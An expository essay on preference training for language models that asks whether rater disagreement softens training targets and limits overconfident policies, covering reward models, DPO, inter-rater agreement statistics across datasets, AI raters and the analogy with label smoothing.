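# Rater disagreement as an accidental safeguard against overconfident policies

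## What is the claim, and what is needed to judge it?

In preference training, people compare answers, and a language model is then trained to give the kind they prefer more often. Each data point consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer a rater preferred. Raters often disagree, and their disagreement may keep the trained model from becoming overconfident. Developers commonly regard the disagreement as a flaw in the data, but removing it may also remove a protection that nobody planned.

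Suppose a prompt asks whether to repair a ten-year-old laptop. Answer A is to replace it, with two reasons. Answer B is a long discussion of both options that leaves the choice to the owner. Three of four raters prefer A, so the comparison is contested. It would be unanimous if all four preferred A. The theory uses the vote share p, the fraction of all raters in the population who prefer the first answer. Four raters are too few to estimate p reliably, but assume it is 0.75 here.

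Preference training is now only one part of a model's later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly covers style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and reasonable people differ about these.

### From four votes to a policy

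The three-to-one split can enter the training data in several forms. A developer can keep all four labels as separate rows, or keep the fraction 0.75 as a soft label, meaning a target between 0 and 1. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the dissent is lost before training starts. The cheapest option is to have one rater label the pair, but then nobody learns what the others would have said. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes this last case. If p is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A, the recorded label is a single draw that favours A with probability p.

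The same split can also have different causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise, where raters make mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where several answers can be right because users want different things. If the flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of what it should have been, the share of recorded labels in favour of A is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. This share is 0.75 if a quarter of raters prefer B and no labels are wrong, but also if every rater prefers A and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The training formulas below do not distinguish between the two cases.

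In the classic pipeline the labels first train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives each answer a single number. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to votes:

p = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a vote share of one half. Inverting the formula shows that the score difference equals the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which for the laptop vote is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the formula as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, and does not claim that human values are really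 a single number.

That loss is

L = − average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the label marks as preferred, y_l is the other one, and the average runs over all recorded comparisons. Each label pushes the scores apart in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the opposite outcome. Three labels for A and one for B balance when the predicted share is 0.75. With four labels for A nothing pushes back, and the loss goes on falling as the gap grows without limit.

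The language model itself now enters as a policy π, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and it measures how far π has moved from the reference. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalized, so a larger β means smaller moves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the policy's answers.

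The problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into minimising the average of ln(π/π_ref) − r/β. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, minus ln Z. The choice of π does not affect Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

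π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training shifts the reference policy towards high-scoring answers. The policy barely changes when β is very large, and it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as β approaches zero. For the laptop prompt, Z cancels from the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by exp(1.1/β). Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so in practice a reinforcement learning algorithm approaches this solution gradually by sampling and scoring answers.

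Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the awkward term with Z disappears on subtraction. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula produces a loss that contains only the policy and its reference:

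L_DPO = − average of ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times a log-ratio of probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data reflect the true vote shares, both methods lead to the same policy. Lambert reports that DPO and its relatives do slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but developers of leading models still use them widely because they are simple.

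### Three meanings of "overconfident"

The worry about overconfidence covers three different faults, and a finding about one need not carry over to the others.

A reward model is overconfident when the vote shares it predicts are too extreme, for instance 0.98 on the laptop comparison. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) measures calibration with the expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In its experiments, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of the training data moves the reward model's predictions towards 0.5. But predictions can also be too close to 0.5, as 0.55 would be for the laptop comparison.

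A policy is overconfident, in one sense, when it puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the extreme case, called "preference collapse", in which a reward-maximising policy with no KL penalty gives probability 1 to the top-scoring answer and 0 to everything else. The size of the score gap has no effect, so a gap of 1.1 leads to the same policy as a gap of 11. Rater disagreement can therefore restrain this concentration only when the KL penalty's weight, β, is above zero.

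Concentration can also be appropriate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. The laptop question is different because a quarter of raters would have rejected A, the answer that the policy always gives.

In everyday speech, an overconfident model is one whose stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. For example, it writes "certainly" before claims that are right 60% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one way preference data can produce this, a confidence bias in which raters choose a fluent wrong answer. Perfectly calibrating the reward model does not help, because if three quarters of raters prefer the assured wrong answer, a model that predicts their votes accurately will score that answer higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fact-checking,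 expert labels, and grounding answers in retrieved documents as remedies. These all add information about what is true, which a split vote may or may not contain.

A policy can have one of these faults without the other. For example, it may put 99% of its probability on the single answer "the evidence is unclear".

### The claim as a chain

The safeguard claim is that disagreement among raters softens the training target, that the softening survives training, that a softer target makes the policy safer, and that cleaning the labels removes the protection. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

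The protection would be accidental in the sense that nobody chose its size or where it applies. Developers choose β and the amount of label smoothing, a technique that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes as penalising overconfident outputs. The amount of rater disagreement is a by-product of the prompts and the hired raters. It softens the target only where raters disagree, so it offers no protection when they agree on a mistake.

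**Disagreement softens the training target.** This can happen only if the disagreement reaches the target, and a majority vote removes it first. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says the standard pipeline assumes that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. On that assumption, a developer loses nothing by merging the votes. Where each pair has one label, every individual target is still a hard 0 or 1, so any softening must come from how the reward model handles similar comparisons with conflicting labels. Many comparisons no longer come from people. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training record the verdicts of a strong AI model. Judging this link requires datasets with several labels per comparison and a record of how their makers merged them.

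**The softening must survive training.** A finite dataset can hide disagreement that exists in the population. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true vote share of 0.8, where a handful of labels may all favour the same answer. Three independent labels will do so about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a single label can never show disagreement. When the labels are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an infinite score gap, and the best-fitting policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) draws the same conclusion for the common format of one recorded pair per prompt. If the lone dissenter on the laptop question happened to be the only rater asked, a network large enough to memorise its labels could learn a confident preference for B.

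Real reward models do not reach infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. They argue that training stops while the scores are still far less extreme than an exact fit to the labels would require, and that these moderate scores keep the policy near its reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Lambert notes that developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Any restraint seen in a trained model may therefore come from short training and have little to do with rater disagreement. Telling the two apart requires runs that vary the amount of disagreement and keep everything else fixed.

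**A softer target makes the policy safer.** The most usable measure of "safer" here is resistance to over-optimisation, where training raises the reward model's score until the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Label noise affects this in two ways. It makes the reward model less extreme, so the policy moves less. It also makes the reward model less accurate, so more of the movement may be in a bad direction. An experiment that reports only final quality can't separate these effects. Comparing policies at equal distance from the reference policy helps to separate them.

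In the closed-form solution, rewards appear only as r/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. If disagreement shrank all scores by the same factor, a developer could get the same result by changing β. To count as a separate safeguard, disagreement would have to shrink specifically those scores where pushing the policy strongly would do harm. Staying close to the reference policy also helps only to the extent that the reference policy behaves well.

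**Cleaning removes the protection.** Label cleaning is any step that removes, corrects or merges labels to reduce disagreement. A recent example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), assumes that one true preference lies behind the conflicting labels, and alternates between estimating that preference and estimating each rater's reliability. On the laptop comparison, such a method would normally choose A and count the dissent as an error, unless the dissenter had a much better record than the other three raters. This improves the data if the fourth rater misclicked, but makes the data misdescribe the population if a quarter of it prefers B. Zhao warns against the second outcome and advises developers to inspect disagreement before treating it as noise.

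Even in that second case, the risk need not rise, because someone who cleans the labels can also raise β or stop training earlier, and either change may restore the lost restraint. A fair test would therefore train on the same comparisons before and after cleaning, and retune β each time.

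## How often do raters disagree, and why?

Two people who label the same comparison typically agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. OpenAI and Anthropic reported rates in this range in the projects that established the preference-training pipeline.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, found that its hired labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On a subset of summaries from a single model, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labelers 77% of the time. The researchers therefore disagreed among themselves about as often as the labelers did, even though they had written the instructions. Their agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy, and rose to about 80% when one of the two was a human-written reference. It reached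 about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, covered a much wider range of tasks with about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and labelled none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic let workers apply their own idea of "helpful" and "harmful", and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. It also dropped comparisons on which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so its dataset has fewer near-ties than the workers saw.

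### From agreement to flip rate

It is tempting to read 73% agreement as a 27% error rate. But two raters disagree when either one of them departs from the majority, so each departs less often than the pair disagrees. Suppose every rater independently picks the majority answer with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick it or both reject it:

agreement a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

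If two raters agree 73% of the time (a = 0.73), each picks the majority answer with probability p of about 0.84 and departs from it 16% of the time. If the majority answer is correct, that 16% is the flip rate ε. By the same calculation, Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a rate of about 24%, and 77% agreement gives 13%.

Someone who mistakes the agreement rate for the vote share will greatly overestimate how much disagreement softens the training target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote share of 0.84 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.65, but reading the agreement rate of 0.73 as the vote share gives a gap of 1.0.

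The conversion assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If p varies, the average agreement is

a = 1/2 + 2 · average of (p − 1/2)²

The agreement rate therefore determines only the average squared distance from an even split. At 73% agreement, the average minority share can range from 16% to 27%. It is 16% if all comparisons have the same vote share. If half of them split 95 to 5 and the other half about two to one, it is 19%. It reaches 27% only if raters all agree on 46% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. In that case "flip rate" would be the wrong name for the minority share, because an evenly split comparison has no correct label to reverse. The softening would also be very uneven, with none on the 46% of comparisons where raters all agree.

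In the summarisation project, where enough labelers had judged the same comparison, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This gives a rough indication of how much the comparisons varied in difficulty. If all were equally hard, and researchers erred as often as labelers, agreement should have risen to about 78%. If labelers had all agreed on some comparisons and chosen at random on the rest, agreement should not have risen, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The actual rise is much closer to the first case. Difficulty clearly did vary, since the researchers' own agreement ranged from 65% to 80%, but labelers can have been choosing purely at random on only a few comparisons.

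The number of raters also affects how many comparisons count as contested. If each rater prefers the first response with probability p, three raters split with probability 3p(1 − p), exactly one and a half times the rate at which two raters disagree. This ratio holds for any mix of easy and hard comparisons. When two raters agree 73% of the time, three will split on about 40% of comparisons. Adding more raters can only raise that share.

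### Datasets with several raters per comparison

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that keep every rater's label. It has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four labels come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha reanalyzed the data and found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

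MultiPref's disagreement rate looks far worse than the 27% in the early projects, but its raters could also declare a tie, and about a quarter of the labels are ties. With more options, raters match by chance less often. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four texts and agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random choice would give 25%.

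Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If all options are equally common, 73% agreement on two options gives a kappa of 0.46. MultiPref's experts score about 0.25, and the four-way choices score 0.17 and 0.28. The textbook calls values above 0.6 acceptable, and all of these fall short. That threshold suits tasks with a correct answer, though, and some comparisons may not have one.

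*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people scored each answer. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's. These figures leave out comparisons on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so the full share of contested comparisons is higher. On 11% of MultiPref's comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better. A version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

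NVIDIA's own figures are much higher. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the same kind of kappa for helpfulness scores started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three ratings closest to each other, and removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, then to 0.791 after the team dropped the answers on which raters still differed widely. By then the team and its contractor had excluded about half of all ratings. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who put the excluded ratings back and measured preferences between answers rather than scores of single answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for NVIDIA's later dataset. A published agreement rate can therefore describe the data after cleaning and be a poor guide to how much the original raters disagreed.

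Raters in a small group may also agree with each other but disagree with another group. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. A developer who had hired only the experts would have recorded all 2,885 as unanimous.

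### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Most datasets have a single label per comparison, so nobody can compute an agreement rate for them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in its data with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels contradicting a classifier's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Share flagged |
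|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These percentages are poor estimates of the flip rate. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, were reversed at random, two independent labels would agree only 52% of the time, but Anthropic measured 63% agreement between its researchers and its workers. The method probably explains part of the gap. Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate sample, but "preferred" only means better than the other answer in the pair. A weak answer can be preferred to a worse one, so a classifier that evaluates the weak answer alone may flag a correct label as wrong.

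A low share of flagged labels can also mislead. It means that a classifier can predict the labels, but a second rater might still have given different ones. Only 3.58% of HelpSteer's labels were flagged, yet the first ratings for its successor, collected under similar guidelines, had a kappa of just 0.465.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gives a lower estimate for HH-RLHF. The paper trained ten reward models on the data, and on about 25% of the comparisons their average score favoured the answer that the rater had rejected. This is close to the 24% implied by Anthropic's agreement rate, although the ten models may share mistakes. The paper then used GPT-4 to relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the original labels where the reward models most strongly opposed them, 54% where the models scored the two answers almost equally, and 96% where the models most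 strongly supported the labels. HH-RLHF therefore seems to contain probable mistakes, near-ties and clear cases, and a single flip rate describes none of these well.

### Sources of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also examined why raters disagree. They developed a list of ten causes, grouped into four classes, from 100 contested comparisons in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new contested comparisons from each. A comparison could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

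| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
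| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In a typical example of verbosity, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. In an example of underspecification, the prompt asks the model to "pretend" to be a database server. One answer describes the server, the other imitates its command line, and the user could have wanted either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors like these influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes by raters.

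The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, which some raters notice and others miss. The table has no category for a rater who was tired or clicked the wrong button. If a careless rater picks the wrong one of two answers that also differ in length, an analyst will probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The sample also left out comparisons with only slight preferences, where raters are most likely to waver. The study shows that most disagreements have a reasonable explanation, but it can't measure how many are accidental.

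Asking the same person twice measures accidental disagreement more directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge replies that drew on stored information about a user, then judge them again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 74% agreement where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". They agreed with themselves no more often than different people agreed with each other in the early OpenAI projects. The sample is tiny and the task is unusual, but a good part of ordinary disagreement may come from people who would answer differently on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that such changes are not always slips, because a rater may form a preference on the spot or answer without having one.

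Disagreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference must have come from raters weighing the two qualities differently. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful.

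### Error, ambiguity and differing values

The three-to-one vote on the laptop question could come from a mistake, an ambiguous prompt or a difference in values. Each would affect the claim that disagreement guards against overconfident policies differently.

If every rater prefers answer A but one misclicks, the vote softens the training target even though the raters actually agree. Random mistakes like this can occur on any comparison, so they discourage confidence even where a confident model would be right.

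Now suppose the raters imagined different owners. The prompt doesn't mention the owner's budget or what the laptop is for, so the dissenter may have pictured someone who can't afford a new one. The raters then disagree because the prompt lacks necessary information, which is when a confident answer is most likely to be wrong for a particular user. This kind of disagreement comes closest to a real safeguard because it makes the training target less extreme where caution is useful. But it can only weaken the preference for one answer over the other, so it can't teach the model to ask about the budget if neither answer does.

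Finally, the dissenter may know all the facts and care more about waste than convenience. Neither more information nor a second round of labelling will remove this disagreement. A softer target then keeps some probability on an answer that a minority wants. Whether that makes the policy safer depends on the question, because a minority preference for short answers is harmless but one for dangerous instructions is not. The vote share also depends on whom the developer hires. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and the gap between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref shows that the choice of raters can change which answer wins.

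No public dataset separates the three causes well. Researchers would have to ask the same raters again to find errors, add context to the prompts to find ambiguity, and compare groups of raters to find differences in values. Even then, groups could differ because of knowledge as well as values, since an expert may see a mistake that a crowdworker misses.

### Disagreement among AI raters

Many preference labels now come from language models, which disagree less than people do, and for different reasons. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often one label differs from the majority of three others. The rate was about 0.34 for people, below 0.2 for single AI raters, and 0.1 for one version of GPT-4.

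These rates differ from pairwise disagreement because the majority of three can itself be wrong. If all comparisons are equally hard, a rate of 0.34 corresponds to about 62% pairwise agreement, near the bottom of the usual human range. The comparison between humans and AI also favors the AI raters, because the human rate measures disagreement between different people, while the rate for a single AI rater measures variation across repeated answers from the same model and prompt. A pool of 13 AI raters, built from three models and various prompts, had a rate of 0.26, still below the human rate.

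Newer measurements are mostly consistent with earlier ones. *TaP* (2025) tested people and language models on 300 comparisons. People agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and the models agreed with each other more than 90%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 model with 468 crowdworkers who scored 900 answers. On a chance-corrected scale, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the typical crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. An AI rater can thus predict the average human judgement better than one person does, but it leaves out most of the variation around that average.

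AI raters can still be inconsistent in ways that people's differing tastes do not explain. Jha showed comparisons to three open-weight models from 2026, then swapped the order of the two answers. One model reversed its preference on 45% of the comparisons and the other two on about 24%. If a developer randomises the order, two labels from the same model will conflict on about half of these comparisons. That is roughly 22% of all comparisons for the first model, which is not far below the human rate, and 12% for the other two. Changing only the output format had an even larger effect, with one model giving the same label in both formats just 47% of the time.

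Replacing human raters with AI raters therefore reduces the disagreement that comes from unclear prompts and differing values, and may add disagreement that depends on how the question is laid out. If the useful part of the safeguard comes from people reading the same prompt differently, a dataset labelled by one AI model will contain little of it, even if the labels are noisy.

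## Do noisy labels do what label smoothing does in a classifier?

Since 2015, engineers have deliberately softened the labels used to train image classifiers, a technique called label smoothing. On average, random labelling errors change the training loss in exactly the same way, which is the main reason to expect rater disagreement to limit a model's overconfidence. But training on a real dataset can turn out very differently from the average.

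### What label smoothing does

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Normally the training target is 1 for the right class and 0 for all others, so the gap between the right class's score and the others grows without limit, as it does with unanimous votes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced label smoothing, argues that the model may then fit its training images too closely and that its excessive confidence makes it slow to adapt.

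Label smoothing moves a little of the target to the other classes. With K classes and a smoothing weight α, the targets are

right class: 1 − α + α/K

every other class: α/K

A finite gap between scores now meets the target exactly, and training narrows any larger gap. The 2015 paper used α = 0.1, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still gives as the typical value. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

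The effect on confidence was much larger. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured the expected calibration error of networks trained with and without smoothing. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one constant.

| Task | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
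| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Smoothing hardly changed accuracy on the two image tasks. It improved calibration because these networks are almost always right on their training images but much less often on new ones, so a target below 1 brings their confidence closer to their accuracy on new images. Temperature scaling improved calibration slightly more without changing the labels, much as a developer can raise β instead of shrinking every reward. In translation, temperature scaling could not fully replace smoothing, which improved output quality more.

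Smoothing also destroys information. It gives all wrong classes the same target, so the network learns to treat a picture of a poodle as equally unlike every other class. Müller and colleagues tested the effect on images of handwritten digits by using the outputs of one network, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error rate from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%.

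*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) splits the label smoothing loss into the ordinary loss and a penalty for departing from equal probabilities. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), the penalty makes a model less confident on all samples, easy or hard. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists smoothing as a remedy for imperfect labels, alongside a gentler method called label relaxation. This method stops raising the recorded label's probability once it reaches 1 − α, but does not lower a probability that is already higher.

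### Why random flips resemble smoothing

Take a task with two classes, and let s be the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The loss is −ln σ(s) if the recorded label is right and −ln σ(−s) if it is wrong. When each label is wrong with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · (−ln σ(s)) + ε · (−ln σ(−s))

This is also the loss for a single soft label that gives the right class 1 − ε and the wrong class ε, so random flips and smoothing have the same average effect. The slope of the expression is σ(s) − (1 − ε). It reaches zero when the predicted probability of the right class is 1 − ε, so the best score gap is

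s = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

At a flip rate of 0.1, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) gives the same formula. The 2015 paper had already described smoothing as the average result of replacing labels at random.

With two classes, a smoothing weight of α corresponds to a flip rate of α/2, because a randomly drawn replacement label matches the original half the time. The usual α of 0.1 therefore matches a flip rate of 5% and a score gap of 2.9. The flip rates of 16% and 24% implied by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreement rates would correspond to α = 0.32 and α = 0.48, three to five times the usual strength.

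The effect of label smoothing also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, α = 0.1 still allows the right class's logit to be 9.1 higher than each of the others. With only two options, the same α limits the gap far more, so results from image classifiers are a poor guide to how much smoothing a preference loss needs.

All of this describes an average over many possible draws of the labels, but a training set contains only one draw, and raters err more often on some items than on others.

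### Memorising a fixed error

A flexible network can memorise a single wrong label and become increasingly confident in it, as with the lone dissenter on the laptop question.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, tested how smoothing interacts with label errors. They replaced 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones, kept those labels fixed, and trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Without smoothing, the network predicted the wrong label it had been given on 17.9% of the corrupted images and the correct label on 39.9%. With α = 0.2, those figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Smoothing partly undid the harm from fixed errors, even though smoothing and random label noise change the loss in the same way on average.

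It is less clear why smoothing helps with noisy labels. Lukasik and colleagues point out that it shrinks a model's weights, which should make it harder for the model to fit individual wrong labels. In the simplest linear case, however, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − α, which changes no decision. They do not give a full explanation.

They also tested methods that correct the loss for a known rate of errors. Backward correction subtracts the kind of term that smoothing adds, and in theory recovers the loss that clean labels would have given. But it made the network more confident in right and wrong labels alike, which raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.111 to between 0.214 and 0.266, depending on the setting. Forward correction, a milder method, was more accurate than smoothing on CIFAR-100, but it also raised the calibration error, to between 0.153 and 0.165. Removing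 the softening that noise causes can therefore make a classifier more accurate but worse calibrated.

A network can memorise an image's label only if the label stays the same. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) started with correct labels and randomly replaced a few in every small batch of training images. Each image was labelled correctly most of the times the network saw it and wrongly at other times, so the network had no fixed error to learn. On handwritten digits, the method reduced the error rate from 10.9% to 6.4% with only 600 training images, and from 0.86% to 0.66% with all 60,000. Xie and colleagues distinguish this deliberate noise from annotators' mistakes, which they expect to do harm.

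Noise redrawn at every step can do more than smoothing. In the same experiments, soft labels with the same average as the redrawn labels gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary training, so the extra effect of redrawing must come from the randomness itself. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) analysed this effect for models trained with a squared loss in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. Ordinary training stops once a model fits every label, but fresh noise keeps moving the model among solutions that fit the data until it reaches one whose predictions change little when its parameters do. In their examples, these were also simpler solutions, such as a curve with fewer bends through the same points.

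Damian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started from two deliberately bad networks that fitted every training label but classified only 76% and 48% of new images correctly. Ordinary training can't improve such networks, because they have no training errors left to correct. When they flipped each label afresh with probability 0.2, the better network reached the accuracy of a normally trained one, and the worse network came within 1% of it.

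Whether rater disagreement acts like fixed or fresh noise depends largely on how developers store it. Blanc and colleagues note that training with fresh noise is equivalent to ordinary training on two copies of each item, with the labels shifted in opposite directions. A preference dataset that keeps all four votes on the laptop question as separate rows is similar, because no model can fit all four. If the dataset keeps only one vote, a flexible model can fit that vote completely. A single pass over the data, which is usual for reward models, also comes close to fresh noise because the model is never trained on the same flipped label twice.

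### One thousand photographs

The effect of noisy labels depends greatly on the model, as a small calculation shows. A classifier might be trained to tell cats from dogs using 1,000 photographs that all show cats. One person labels each photograph, and each label has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, so about 100 cats are labeled "dog".

The most flexible model learns a separate score for each photograph. A rigid model treats all cats alike and learns a single score. A model of intermediate flexibility sorts the photographs into 100 groups of ten, perhaps by breed, and learns one score per group. The table gives the log-odds of "cat" that best fit the labels.

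| Model | Correct labels, smoothed to 0.9 | Hard labels, 10% flipped once |
|---|---|---|
| One score per photograph | 2.2 on all | No upper limit on about 900, no lower limit on about 100 |
| One score per group of ten | 2.2 on all | No upper limit on about 35 groups, 2.2 on about 39, lower on about 26 |
| One score for all | 2.2 | About 2.2, usually within 0.2 |

Smoothing has the same effect on every model. Flipped labels closely match this effect only in the rigid model, where the 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones all affect the same score. They don't reduce the flexible model's confidence at all, so it is completely certain about every photograph, including the tenth it gets wrong.

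In the middle model, chance determines whether wrong labels limit a group's score. A group of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no wrong labels, in which case nothing limits its score. Another group may have three wrong labels, which limit its log-odds to 0.8 even though its cats are no harder to recognise. Large networks probably resemble this model more than the other two, since they generalise across similar items but can also learn exceptions.

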